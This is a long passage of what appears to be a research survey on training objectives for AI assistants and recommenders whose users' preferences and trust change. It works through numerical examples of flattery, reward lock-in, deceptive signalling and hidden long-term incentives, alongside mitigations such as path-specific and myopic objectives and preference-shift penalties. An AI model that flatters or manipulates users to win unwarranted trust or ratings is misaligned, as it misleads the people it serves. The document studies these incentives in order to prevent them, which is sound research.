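*Initial reward* uses the user's judgement at the start. If later changes of mind don't count, the assistant seems to have no incentive to cause them. This works for Bob when he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, however, the best policy under this objective is to keep showing him conspiracy theories forever. If he stopped believing them, the system would lead him back to them. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Periodic retraining may not fix it, because a user whom the system has kept in one state will ask for the same again. Lock-in could also affect trust. If a user starts out believing that the assistant is never wrong, an assistant trained on that user's initial ratings would have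 no incentive to teach them when to check its answers.

Optimizing a user's initial reward can also push the user away from the state that reward is based on. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An assistant that serves this ambition turns him into a poet and keeps him one, even though he then rates every step at −10. The change in him is a side effect of pursuing poetry, which earns the reward but makes him miserable.

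*Natural-shifts reward* scores each step by what the user would have thought by then if the system had left them alone. This allows for ordinary changes of mind and gives no credit for changes the assistant caused. It therefore also gives no credit for helping the user become wiser than they would have been. It fails Derek too, because he keeps his ambition when left alone, and an objective based on that ambition favours poetry. In the three-reply case it gives the same result as initial reward: flattery no longer gains anything from trust, but it still earns the most reward because users enjoy it. The developer also has to estimate these hypothetical views, which researchers have tried in simulated recommender systems.

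*Constrained real-time reward* allows only policies that leave the user's natural evolution unchanged, then picks the one with the best real-time reward. This rules out all influence, including teaching. For Bob and Derek, only inaction satisfies the constraint. In the three-reply case, the warm reply changes which answers the user follows, so the constraint excludes it along with flattery. The plain reply wins, though the warm one would serve the user better. A cruder measurement would give a better result here. If the developer tracked only overall reliance, which is the same after the warm and plain replies, the warm reply would pass and win. But a reply that led users to follow 10% of the sure answers and 90% of the unsure ones would also pass, and it would win if users liked it enough, leaving them with a value of only 0.30.

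*Privileged reward* evaluates everything from one state θ* that the developer considers right. This might be the user without their cognitive biases, or an ideal observer who is calm, impartial and fully informed. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal to do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, is another example. If the developer picks θ* well, the objective has a good target. But nobody can ask an ideal observer for ratings, and Derek's case shows that serving one fixed state can still drive the real user away from that state.

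The choice of θ* is less arbitrary for trust than for values, since there is a fact about how often the assistant is right. Carroll and colleagues mention the option of rating each step as the user would with correct beliefs. In the three-reply case, a user who knew what each answer was worth would rate the second turn at its real value, which is highest after the warm reply. The warm reply also has the highest total once the first-turn ratings are added, at 1.50 compared with 1.32 for flattery and 1.10 for the plain reply. To calculate this, the developer needs to know the real value of the answers, which is feasible for tile quantities but much less so for advice about a marriage.

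### When every version of the user agrees

The last objective takes a different approach and doesn't choose among the versions. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the user likes it at least as much as inaction:

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(π_noop; θ) for every θ,

where EU(π; θ) is the total reward that a user in state θ would expect from policy π. Many policies may pass, and inaction always does. Carroll and colleagues therefore add that no other passing policy may be better for one version of the user without being worse for another. They call the combination *ParetoUD*. It never has to weigh one version's ratings against another's, and it permits influence that everyone welcomes. Their example is Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook and the teacher would each have preferred their own career, but both think that staying stuck is worst, as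 does Taylor now. The assistant may therefore encourage either choice.

Most of the paper's examples have less favorable results. Natural Bob objects to any conspiracy theory at any step, so inaction is the only policy that passes. Carroll and colleagues accept this and say that in such cases the developer should ask whether to build the system at all.

The test has a different weakness in the three-reply case. Suppose users rate the first reply the same however much they trust the assistant. They all then prefer flattery, at 0.9, to the plain reply, at 0.6, so flattery passes the test. It also beats the warm reply. Agreement among all versions of the user doesn't protect the user if none of them knows what harm the flattery will do.

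One remedy is to add a version of the user who does know. Carroll and colleagues note that including a state the user could never reach makes the test stricter. If the added version is fully informed and cares only about how the renovation turns out, flattery fails because it scores 0.42, below the plain reply's 0.50. The warm reply passes with 0.70. But a policy that randomly flatters 71% of users and gives the other 29% the warm reply also passes, because it averages just over 0.50, and no other passing policy is better for everyone. The criterion therefore guarantees that the assistant does no harm on average, but it allows flattery to cancel nearly all the benefit of the warm reply.

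### Two stories with the same numbers

Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100. This case has the same states, actions, probabilities and rewards as Bob's, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone.

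Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right behaviour may be impossible to identify from the mathematical structure. An objective that depends only on that structure has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so if a system were to start at random with either of them, the objective would produce the wrong behaviour for one. Their argument requires only that the two cases deserve different answers. They do not insist that nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reasons for wanting to rest.

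The same can happen with trust. Suppose a good doctor keeps calling a patient to discuss treatment, and the patient is wary of doctors after a bad experience. At first she resents each call (−100) and would rather be left in peace (10). Once she trusts the doctor, she values each call (100) and would feel abandoned without it (−100). Now suppose a fraudster keeps calling a lonely widower about an investment. He resents the first call as much as the patient did, and later values the calls as much as she does.

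With three or more calls, real-time reward favors continuing to call for both the doctor and the fraudster. Final reward does too, because both the patient and the widower end up glad that someone persisted. Initial reward, natural-shifts reward, the constrained objective and unambiguous desirability all favor stopping in both cases. Only privileged reward can favor continuing for the doctor and stopping for the fraudster, and only if the developer has already decided to use the preferences of the trusting version of the patient and the wary version of the widower.

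One objection is that the table leaves out the most important facts, the patient's health and the widower's savings. If the developer includes these in s, the two stories no longer look the same. Carroll and colleagues admit that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description. They answer that no developer can list everything that matters and collect accurate ratings of all of it, so a real system may well learn much the same numbers for cases that call for opposite treatment. This answer is persuasive for a general-purpose assistant but weaker for a narrow one, such as a kitchen planner, whose developer can record how the advice turned out.

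Even complete records of outcomes would not fully separate benign rapport from manipulative cultivation. Suppose the fraudster's worthless-looking fund happens to do well. The widower is richer, but he would have trusted the man just as much had the fund collapsed. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues' test for warranted trust depends on what would happen to trust if the adviser got worse, but T describes only the adviser the user actually has. A developer could add the adviser's quality, q, to the model and check whether T(θ′ | θ, a, q) changes with q. The patient's trust would fall if the treatment stopped working, while the widower's would stay the same however bad the fund was. The enlarged model can therefore distinguish the two cases, but the developer had to decide beforehand that trust ought to depend on quality, and could not have derived that from the original states and rewards.

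### Acceptable trade-offs without a best answer

Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct objective for users who change, but they do not consider the problem hopeless. They argue that people help friends whose wishes change, in ways most of us accept, without a theory of which self should count. People also make group decisions despite proofs that no method of combining preferences is ideal. In their view, developers have to trade off conservative systems, which may do little, against systems that rest on a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable, but they offer no test of acceptability. The comparison with friends is also somewhat weak, because a friend affects a few people who can argue back, while one chatbot policy applies to everyone who uses it.

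Refusing to make that judgement also causes problems. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper by Nora Ammann, argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change. Lock-in prevents legitimate change, and a system that avoids all influence can't help anyone who wants to change.

Philosophers and economists faced a similar difficulty with *nudges*, changes in how a government or company presents options to steer people's choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off as judged by themselves. Pettigrew (2023) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that this test often seems to go wrong when the nudge leads to an experience that changes the person's values. Pettigrew's stronger condition is that people approve of the nudge both before and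 after it. Unambiguous desirability extends this condition from single nudges to whole policies, and it has the same drawback, since the wary patient's early objection would stop the good doctor.

Another approach is to treat a change of preference as discovering what one wanted all along, and to aim for the preferences a well-informed person would have. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that this avoids the hard case, in which someone's informed preferences change and the new ones are no more rational than the old. The objection has less force for trust in an assistant's competence, since users can be right or wrong about that. It applies more strongly to trust that the assistant acts in the user's interest, because people's views of their own interests can change in this way.

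Several authors would judge a change in the user by how it comes about. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that people care about what changes their preferences, and generally welcome changes they bring about themselves by learning. A user might be happy for an assistant to win their trust with its track record but not with compliments. Representing this requires reward functions that rate the move from θ to θ′ itself, an extension that Carroll and colleagues also suggest. But the assistant may also influence users' views on which influences are acceptable. The widower, for example, may come to think that charm is a good reason to trust someone. The developer should therefore find out what users think about this before the assistant can influence them.

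*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, from philosophical inquiry in the Socratic tradition, which lets people change their views while keeping their autonomy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) focuses on the person's situation, including whether they understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their aims. A fraud victim usually fails at least one of these tests. Both ideas need some restraint as training objectives, since someone who asks how many tiles to buy does not want a Socratic dialogue.

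Kanwal and Tran (2026) make the most detailed of the later proposals in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in practice, and they treat influence on users as normal and unavoidable. Their system would maximise an estimate of the user's well-being within limits on how it may change the user. Some limits protect the harmony between the user's short-term wants and deeper values, require that the user endorse the result at the end, and keep options open when the system is unsure what the user wants. The other two limits, *bounded influence* and *epistemic integrity*, bear most directly on trust. The paper is a mathematical sketch without experiments, but the three-reply case shows how these two limits might work.

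Bounded influence caps the distance between the user's preferences under the assistant's policy and under a baseline, which could be inaction or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. Suppose the developer caps changes in reliance the same way, with the plain reply as the baseline. With the plain reply, the user follows 50% of sure answers and 50% of unsure ones. The warm reply changes these figures to 90% and 10%, and flattery changes them to 90% and 90%. Both replies change each figure by 40 percentage points, so they are the same distance from the baseline, and any cap that blocks flattery also blocks the warm reply.

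A better requirement is epistemic integrity, which says that the expected error must not increase in any factual belief that shapes the user's preferences. If one infers beliefs from which answers users follow, flattery reduces their mistakes about sure answers from 50% to 10% but raises their mistakes about unsure answers from 50% to 90%. A developer who pooled the two would see a 50% error rate before and after, and would accept flattery. Kanwal and Tran apply the limit to each belief separately, so flattery fails. The warm reply passes because it reduces both kinds of mistake to 10%, and it earns a higher total rating than the plain reply.

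The developer would have to enforce the limit on every reply, because an assistant that flattered half its users and gave the rest the warm reply would keep the average error on unsure answers at 50%. The developer would also need to know which answers are reliable. Kanwal and Tran restrict the limit to factual errors and advise caution where there is little evidence. The limit can therefore correct a user who overestimates the assistant's knowledge of building rules, but it is less useful when the user and the developer disagree about the user's interests.

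## Scoring the assistant against a user it has not influenced

To enforce epistemic integrity, a developer has to know which answers are reliable. A developer who doesn't know this can still stop rewarding the assistant for changing the user's trust, by scoring each reply as if that trust had developed without the assistant's influence. This takes four steps:

1. Choose which part of the user's state to protect, in this case trust.
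2. Choose a default policy, such as an assistant that always answers plainly.
3. Predict how the user's trust would develop under the default policy.
4. Score the real assistant's replies as if trust had developed that way, whatever actually happened to it.

The prediction in step 3 is the *uninfluenced-user baseline*. The assistant may still change the user's trust, but this no longer affects its score. Natural-shifts reward uses a similar baseline only to judge what happened, whereas here the baseline also determines what the user does next, such as whether they check an answer.

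### Cutting the path through trust

Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of score a *path-specific objective*, because it counts only some of the paths by which an action affects the reward. For a chatbot, the paths look roughly like this:

```
reply         ───────→  conversation  ───────→  rating
reply         ── ✕ ──→  trust         ───────→  rating
conversation  ── ✕ ──→  trust
trust         ───────→  conversation
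```

Each arrow means that one thing affects another, and a cross marks an arrow that the objective removes. A reply can raise the rating through its content or through the user's trust. Farquhar and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that, in such diagrams, an agent making a single decision can have an incentive to control trust only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through trust to the reward. Removing the arrow from reply to trust breaks the obvious chain, but the developer must also remove the arrow from conversation to trust. Otherwise the assistant could gain by getting the user to keep a list of its successes, which would later raise the user's trust.

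The score of a reply a is then

score(a) = U(a, π, Z(ā)),

where U is the total reward, π is the policy the assistant will follow in later turns, and ā is the default reply. Z(ā) is the trust the user would have had at each later point if the assistant had given ā. Ordinary training uses Z(a), the trust that follows from the actual reply, and is otherwise the same.

No experiment can directly measure this score in a conversation longer than one step, because it would need a user who has read the flattering reply but trusts the assistant as much as someone who read the plain one. The developer therefore has to simulate the user or make further assumptions about how trust and behaviour combine.

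Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the baseline:

| Baseline | Trust that the score assumes | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Default policy | What it would be with the default assistant | A simulation of how users respond to that assistant |
| Assumed drift | What a simple rule predicts, such as a slight rise with each conversation | Knowledge of how trust usually changes |
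| Frozen state | What it was when the assistant chose its reply | A measurement of trust at that moment |

They consider the default policy the most principled choice and the other two useful shortcuts. Whichever the developer picks, the baseline must not depend, even indirectly, on the reply being scored or on the version of the assistant in training. For example, if a developer updates the "normal" level of trust every month from the latest assistant's users, any trust the assistant wins by flattery becomes part of the baseline. If the baseline always equals the trust the current assistant produces, the objective reduces to ordinary training.

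A preference model that stays fixed during training freezes the raters' general tastes, but it does not provide a frozen baseline. The raters read whole conversations, so their scores still reflect any trust that the assistant built up along the way.

### A person in the way

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can get past only by pushing them into a river. The push itself earns no reward.

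An ordinary agent barges, then takes the short way and earns a total of 10. The path-specific agent is scored as if the person stays on the path, so barging would not open the short way. It therefore takes the long way and earns 1.

A penalty of more than 9 for barging would also work here, because it would make the long way better. But the designer can set that penalty only because everyone agrees that pushing people into rivers is bad, and nobody can specify a similar penalty for each change in a user's trust.

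The agent still responds to the person's actual position. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that acts at random 10% of the time and so occasionally pushes the person in by accident. When that happens, the agent takes the short way, because the frozen baseline restarts from the actual position at each decision. The agent's average reward rises to 1.43. A chatbot trained this way would likewise use trust it had gained by accident. It would have no reason to win a user's confidence, but if a user already believed everything it said, it would give whatever answer scored best with such a user, possibly a confident one without caveats.

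### Less drift in a simulated recommender

The same paper tests the method in a simulation of content recommendation taken from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks choose articles for users and receive a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users grow more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. This selection favours networks that make users' tastes more predictable, since predictable users click more.

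For the path-specific version, the researchers scored each network on the clicks it would have received from users with baseline preferences. They tried three baselines: frozen preferences, the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations, and preferences in which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more appealing at every step. All three reduced preference drift by similar amounts, though the random-recommendation baseline reduced it slightly more. Accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer.

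But preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because people in this simulation come to like what they see. An accurate recommender keeps showing people their favourite topics, so it changes their preferences faster, even when it gains nothing by doing so. The simulation therefore lacks stability, and removing the incentive to change preferences is not enough to protect its users. Trust in a chatbot may be unstable in the same way. An assistant raises trust by being usually right, and some users may then stop checking its answers, even on the kinds of questions it often gets wrong.

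The recommenders also built loyalty, which the researchers did not try to prevent. They treated preferences as delicate but assumed that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. As they intended, the baselines had no appreciable effect on loyalty. A chatbot designer faces the same choice about trust, but it is harder because a chatbot can win trust with compliments. A recommender in the simulation can't win loyalty that way, since loyalty rises only when someone clicks on an article. Treating trust like loyalty would still reward the assistant for flattery, while treating it like preferences would give the assistant no credit for trust it deserves. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

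### Penalising unwanted shifts

Removing a system's incentive to influence users does not stop it from influencing them as a side effect. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* and propose penalising the changes in users' preferences directly. The designer first lists some *safe shifts*, which are ways users' preferences could develop that the designer trusts not to be particularly harmful. The paper uses two. In one, users keep their initial preferences. In the other, their preferences change as they would with a random recommender, which roughly approximates a person seeing all the available content and choosing freely. No such list will be complete, so the method also penalises some harmless changes.

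The score for each step is

engagement now + ν₁ × engagement by initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement by natural preferences,

where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. All three terms concern the item that the real, influenced user picked. If a recommender leads people to pick things that they would otherwise have disliked, the last two terms fall, whether or not anything rewarded the change. A path-specific objective would not count that against the recommender.

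The experiment used simulated users who choose more predictably when they have certain tastes, so a recommender can raise long-term engagement by moving them towards those tastes. The table compares two recommenders trained for the long term, one on engagement alone and one on all three terms with equal weights:

| Measure | Engagement only | Penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement now | 7.49 | 5.28 |
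| Engagement by initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Engagement by natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The rise in the sum is unsurprising, since the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it. The roughly 30% fall in engagement is more informative. Users engaged less, but they picked items that they would also have enjoyed without the recommender's influence. This trade-off may not be the same in real services, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting that rewards manipulation.

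In practice, a designer would have to estimate users' preferences, because nobody can observe them directly. The researchers therefore trained a model of users on 7,500 simulated histories of slates and choices, trained recommenders against this model, and compared its estimates with the true values. For the penalised recommender, the model estimated a sum of 15.15, close to the true 15.52. For the recommender trained on engagement alone, it estimated 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. It also estimated that users with their natural preferences would have approved of this recommender's choices (1.48), when in fact they would have disapproved (−1.83). The model still ranked the recommenders correctly, but it was least accurate about the manipulative one, for which designers most need an accurate warning.

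### Trust held at the plain-reply level

In the three-reply case, suppose the developer protects trust and uses the plain reply as the default. The score then fixes reliance at 50%, as the audit did, so turn 2 scores 0.80 whichever first reply the assistant gives. The flattering reply still scores highest in total, at 1.70, compared with 1.60 for the warm reply and 1.40 for the plain one, because users enjoy it more.

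To keep the user's enjoyment from affecting the score, the developer needs to score turn 1 differently. Suppose someone other than the user judges the comments on the renovation plan and ignores the tone. This judge gives the plain and warm replies 0.7 each, because they make the same comments, and gives flattery 0.6. With trust held fixed, the plain and warm replies tie at 1.50 and flattery gets 1.40.

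Flattery now scores lowest, but the plain and warm replies score the same, even though the warm reply serves users best. If the three replies start out equally likely, training at β = 20 reduces flattery to 6% and splits the rest evenly between plain and warm. The average real value of turn 2 is then 0.59, compared with 0.42 if the assistant always flattered and 0.70 if it always gave the warm reply. A user who checked everything would get 0.60.

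The tie is not entirely the baseline's fault. Second-turn ratings never gave the warm reply credit for showing users which answers to follow, even before the developer held trust fixed. The cost of the baseline becomes visible when the developer can measure the real value of turn 2 and uses it in place of the ratings:

| First reply | Quality + rating, trust held | Quality + real value | Quality + real value, trust held |
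|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Warm and informative | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Flattering | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.10 |

When replies are scored on real value without a baseline, the warm reply is clearly ahead. Adding a baseline that holds trust fixed removes its lead over the plain reply, because that lead came entirely from teaching users when to trust the assistant. The baseline also raises flattery's score from 1.02 to 1.10, because the misplaced trust that flattery causes no longer counts against it. A developer who can measure value well should therefore not add this baseline.

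A path-specific objective can remove some paths to trust and keep others. For example, the developer could cut the path from praise to trust and keep the one from information about reliability. With real value as the turn-2 score, the totals would be 1.20 for plain, 1.40 for warm and 1.10 for flattery. To do this, someone must decide which parts of each reply are information and which are praise, and the simulated user must be able to respond to one while ignoring the other. Whoever draws the diagram therefore has to answer the hard question of which means of gaining trust are legitimate.

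The developer could also add the baseline score to the ordinary one, as Carroll and colleagues do for recommenders. With the independent quality score and second-turn ratings, flattery gets 1.56 normally and 1.40 with trust held, while the other replies get 1.50 either way. If the baseline score has weight w, flattery loses when

1.56 + 1.40w < 1.50 + 1.50w,

which means w must exceed 0.6. This weakens the influence incentive instead of removing it, and the necessary weight depends on how much trust flattery can win, which the developer may not know.

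This scoring takes more than a tie-break away from an assistant whose whole job is to inform someone. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives in two small signalling games. In one, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and wants to avoid an attack, and its opponent attacks if it sees the defender retreat. The best unrestricted policy is never to retreat, which deceives the opponent whenever the defender is weak. When the researchers removed the path from the defender's action to the opponent's decision, the defender learned to retreat honestly when weak. Under the game's payoffs, honesty lowers the defender's average only slightly, from 2.9 to 2.8.

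In the other game, one player knows a number and the other has to guess it. The informed player usually scores when the guess is right, but one time in ten it can score more by misleading the guesser. It can earn reward only through the guesser's decision. With that path removed from the objective, every policy scored the same and the player learned nothing, not even to report the number truthfully. A chatbot rewarded only for the quality of its users' decisions would have the same problem if the objective removed every path through their beliefs.

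Sahbane and colleagues got honest reporting in both games with a different method, *shielding*, which checks each new policy against a formal definition of deception and accepts only those that pass. This works in a tiny game because the program can check every possible situation. Shielding also needs a safe starting policy, and no comparable check exists for an open-ended conversation.

### Which default suits a chatbot

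A recommender can show random items as its default. The developer of a chatbot would learn nothing useful about normal trust from random text, so they must pick some other default.

The most literal choice is a user with no assistant. Having never used the assistant, this user would base any trust in it on its reputation and would follow none of its answers. In the three-reply case, turn 2 would then be worth 0.60 whichever first reply the assistant gave. The first replies would rank the same as with the plain default, because any fixed level of reliance adds the same amount to each.

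The default matters more for later replies, which the assistant will fit to the imagined user. Suppose that in turn 2 it can list its sources. Reading them takes time worth 0.05 for every user, but they save 0.15 for a user who checks the answer, so listing them is worthwhile if more than a third of users check. The assistant lists its sources if the default is no assistant, where the score is calculated as if everyone checks, or the plain default, where half of users check. But if the developer takes an existing, flattering assistant as the default because plenty of data is available, the best-scoring reply leaves the sources out, because the misplaced trust that assistant created means only 10% of users check.

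Freezing trust at the level of a first-time user avoids that problem, needs little simulation, and suits short conversations. But someone who has used the assistant for months has better grounds for judging it, and an assistant that treats them as a newcomer will explain and justify far more than they need. Newcomers can also misjudge the assistant. Some participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues checked every answer because they underestimated the chatbot, and an assistant scored against a frozen baseline gets no credit for correcting that mistake.

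The best general default is probably a plain-toned assistant with the same knowledge and interface as the one being scored. Users can come to trust this default as they see good answers, which makes it a realistic baseline for long conversations, but praise and charm don't add to that trust. The interface also influences people, so if the default had a different one, the comparison would mix the interface's effects with those of the assistant's actions. Kanwal and Tran model the two separately, since designers control the interface and training determines the assistant's actions.

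Any default baseline carries over problems the user already has. Kanwal and Tran note that a baseline without intervention is inadequate where people are already developing in harmful ways, as with addiction. A user who defers to the assistant on every question would probably also defer to a plain-toned one, and the objective would not reward helping them to think for themselves. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* criticises both recommender proposals on related grounds. It calls the random slate a merely pragmatic definition of "natural", and argues that only the user's own view of a change can determine whether the influence was welcome.

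### Errors in simulated users

To predict trust under a default policy, developers would most likely use language models as stand-ins for users. The best test of whether these models rely on answers as people do is *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026). It compared models with 50 people from an earlier study, who had seen the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to use it or look the matter up. People relied on confidently worded answers 83% to 90% of the time and on doubtfully worded ones 6% to 15% of the time. One small model never relied on any answer, while another relied on doubtfully worded answers most of the time. The closest model's rates differed from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average.

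The models were no better at predicting differences between subjects such as mathematics and law. The best one had an error of 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have given an error of 4.6. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with new people would give an error of about 3.5. They tested open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Stronger models may do better, but checking this would require comparing them with people too.

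In the three-reply case, this error would do no harm if the baseline overestimated reliance by the same amount for every first reply, because each score would rise equally and the order would stay the same. But a simulated user also reads the first reply and may respond to it even when told to keep trust fixed, so the error could differ between replies. An error of 22.5 points in how often the user follows answers changes the turn-2 score by 0.09, almost as much as the 0.10 by which flattery scores below the other two replies.

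In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people for their views on topics such as universal basic income, before and after they read three online comments. Six language models then tried to reproduce each person's response. When given the person's real initial view, five of the six showed no systematic lean in either direction, though they still missed individual answers by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. Without it, all six failed, even when given details of personality and background. A developer should therefore measure a user's initial trust instead of inferring it from a profile. The models also changed their views more often than people did, but by less. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors can build up when each simulated round starts from the last one's output. A default policy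 would have to run this way in a long conversation.

A simulated user trained on logs from one assistant can also mispredict how people behave with another. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) trained simulated shoppers on conversations with several assistant styles, then paired them with a very terse assistant that was not in their training data. Real shoppers wrote 11.7 words per turn to this assistant, and 11.9% showed negative sentiment. The standard simulator wrote 25.4 words per turn and was negative 26.8% of the time. Across all four unfamiliar assistants, the variance of the simulator's total word count was 1.8 times the human figure in two-turn conversations and 7.2 times in conversations of six turns or more.

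The paper traces the problem to labels that describe a user after the conversation is over. Someone labelled "easily frustrated" may simply have had a bad assistant. Likewise, someone labelled "trusting" in a flattering assistant's logs may have become so because of the flattery. A simulator that uses this label would show too much trust in the plain-toned default, giving the new assistant a baseline that already contains the old one's influence.

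Tennenholtz and colleagues reduce the error by updating the simulated user's state at each turn, using only what has happened so far, and by giving the simulator the new assistant's instructions. With both changes, the simulator wrote 11.8 words per turn to the terse assistant and was negative 12.2% of the time. Neither measure concerns trust, but the method suits this purpose because a company's logs may not include a plain-toned default assistant.

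*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that more generally capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration, so assistants looked more successful with them than they were with people. Overly cooperative simulated users would probably also make normal trust look higher than it is.

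A developer can avoid part of this by randomly giving some real users the plain-toned assistant and recording which answers they follow. This measures the baseline directly, so the simulator is only needed to combine it with the replies of the assistant in training.

### Training a language model on a listener's beliefs

The closest experiment with a language model was designed to protect beliefs instead of trust, and it compared those beliefs with the truth. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had one model play a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house, and another play the buyer. They tracked what the buyer believed about features such as the size of the house.

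One of the measures they considered was the total change in the buyer's beliefs, which amounts to using the buyer's earlier beliefs as a baseline. They rejected it as a guide to deception because correcting a buyer's mistake changes beliefs as much as misleading them does. Their own measure, *belief misalignment*, is

(distance from the truth after − distance from the truth before) / number of the seller's turns.

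The score is positive when the seller misleads the buyer and negative when the seller corrects them. In 60 conversations rated by people, it had a correlation of 0.79 with their judgements of deception, slightly higher than the 0.74 for the size of the change.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reduce belief misalignment. The trained model scored 0.11 on a scale where higher means more misleading, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version. Its reward on the seller's task was 0.40, compared with 0.53. Abdulhai and colleagues consider this loss small, though it is about a quarter of the reward. Some loss is to be expected when a seller can no longer make a small house sound better than it is. A simpler method, training the model to imitate a filtered set of conversations, lowered the misalignment score to 0.25 with almost no loss of reward.

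Because the buyer was also a language model, the result shows that training can reduce misleading statements to a simulated listener, but not how real buyers would respond. To apply the measure to trust, a developer would compare the user's expectations with how often the assistant is right on each kind of question. This would reward the warm reply for teaching users when to rely on the assistant, but the developer would need to know how reliable the assistant is, which scoring against an uninfluenced user does not require.

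## Shortening the horizon and adding an overseer's approval

To score an assistant against an uninfluenced user, a developer has to predict how that user would have behaved, and simulated users often get this wrong. A developer can avoid the prediction by using a *myopic objective*, which credits each action only with its immediate reward. Trust gained in turn 1 may still raise the rating in turn 2, but the turn-1 reply gets no credit for that, so training doesn't reward the assistant for building trust to raise later ratings.

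With the shortened horizon, only the turn-1 ratings count in the three-reply case, and flattery still scores higher than the warm reply, 0.9 to 0.8. Its lead is the same as when trust is held at the plain-reply level, because both methods remove the incentive to influence users, but users still enjoy flattery.

### What counts as one step

The effect of a myopic objective depends on how much conversation fits into one step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, say that a step ends when the system receives a reward or a response that it could react to. For a chatbot they suggest a single turn of dialogue, but a developer could choose a shorter or longer unit:

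| Step | What counts towards an action's score | How winning trust can still raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Token (a word or part of one) | A score for that token | Hardly at all, but nobody can judge advice one token at a time |
| Turn | The rating of the whole reply | Praise at the start can raise the rating of the advice after it |
| Session | Every rating in the conversation | Flattery in turn 1 raises the ratings in later turns |
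| Retraining cycle | Every rating before the next version | Trusting users come back and rate the assistant higher |

Standard RLHF usually has a horizon of one turn, since the preference model scores one reply at a time. Many chatbots therefore already have a myopic objective, and some still flatter their users. The horizon can also be longer than the developer intends. If users rate whole conversations and the developer applies that rating to every reply, training rewards the first reply for building trust that helps in the tenth turn.

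### How long-term incentives return

Even a developer who gives each action only its immediate reward may end up with a system that plans ahead. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested for this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
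|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating gives up reward now for more later, much like winning a user's trust, so a myopic agent should defect.

Simple myopic learners almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. Each learner still received only immediate rewards, but large populations often came to cooperate because cooperators had higher scores at selection time. The researchers call an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though it were absent. They found that adding selection could reveal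 a hidden incentive.

Selection revealed the incentive even when it took place after every round, probably because an agent's current move is correlated with its previous one. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it collects the higher rewards in the second row of the table. The same correlation can distort what a single agent learns without a population. With a horizon of one step, an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

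A company could bring back the incentive in the same way by testing two versions of a chatbot on separate groups of users and keeping the one with the higher average rating per turn. In turn 2, users already trust the flattering version, so it earns 0.96 for the same answers that earn the warm version 0.80. Each rating covers only its own turn, but the company still selects for trust. Repeated retraining on users' ratings can also select for trust if it compares ratings from different conversations. Comparing several replies to the same conversation avoids the problem, because the user's earlier trust is the same for all of them.

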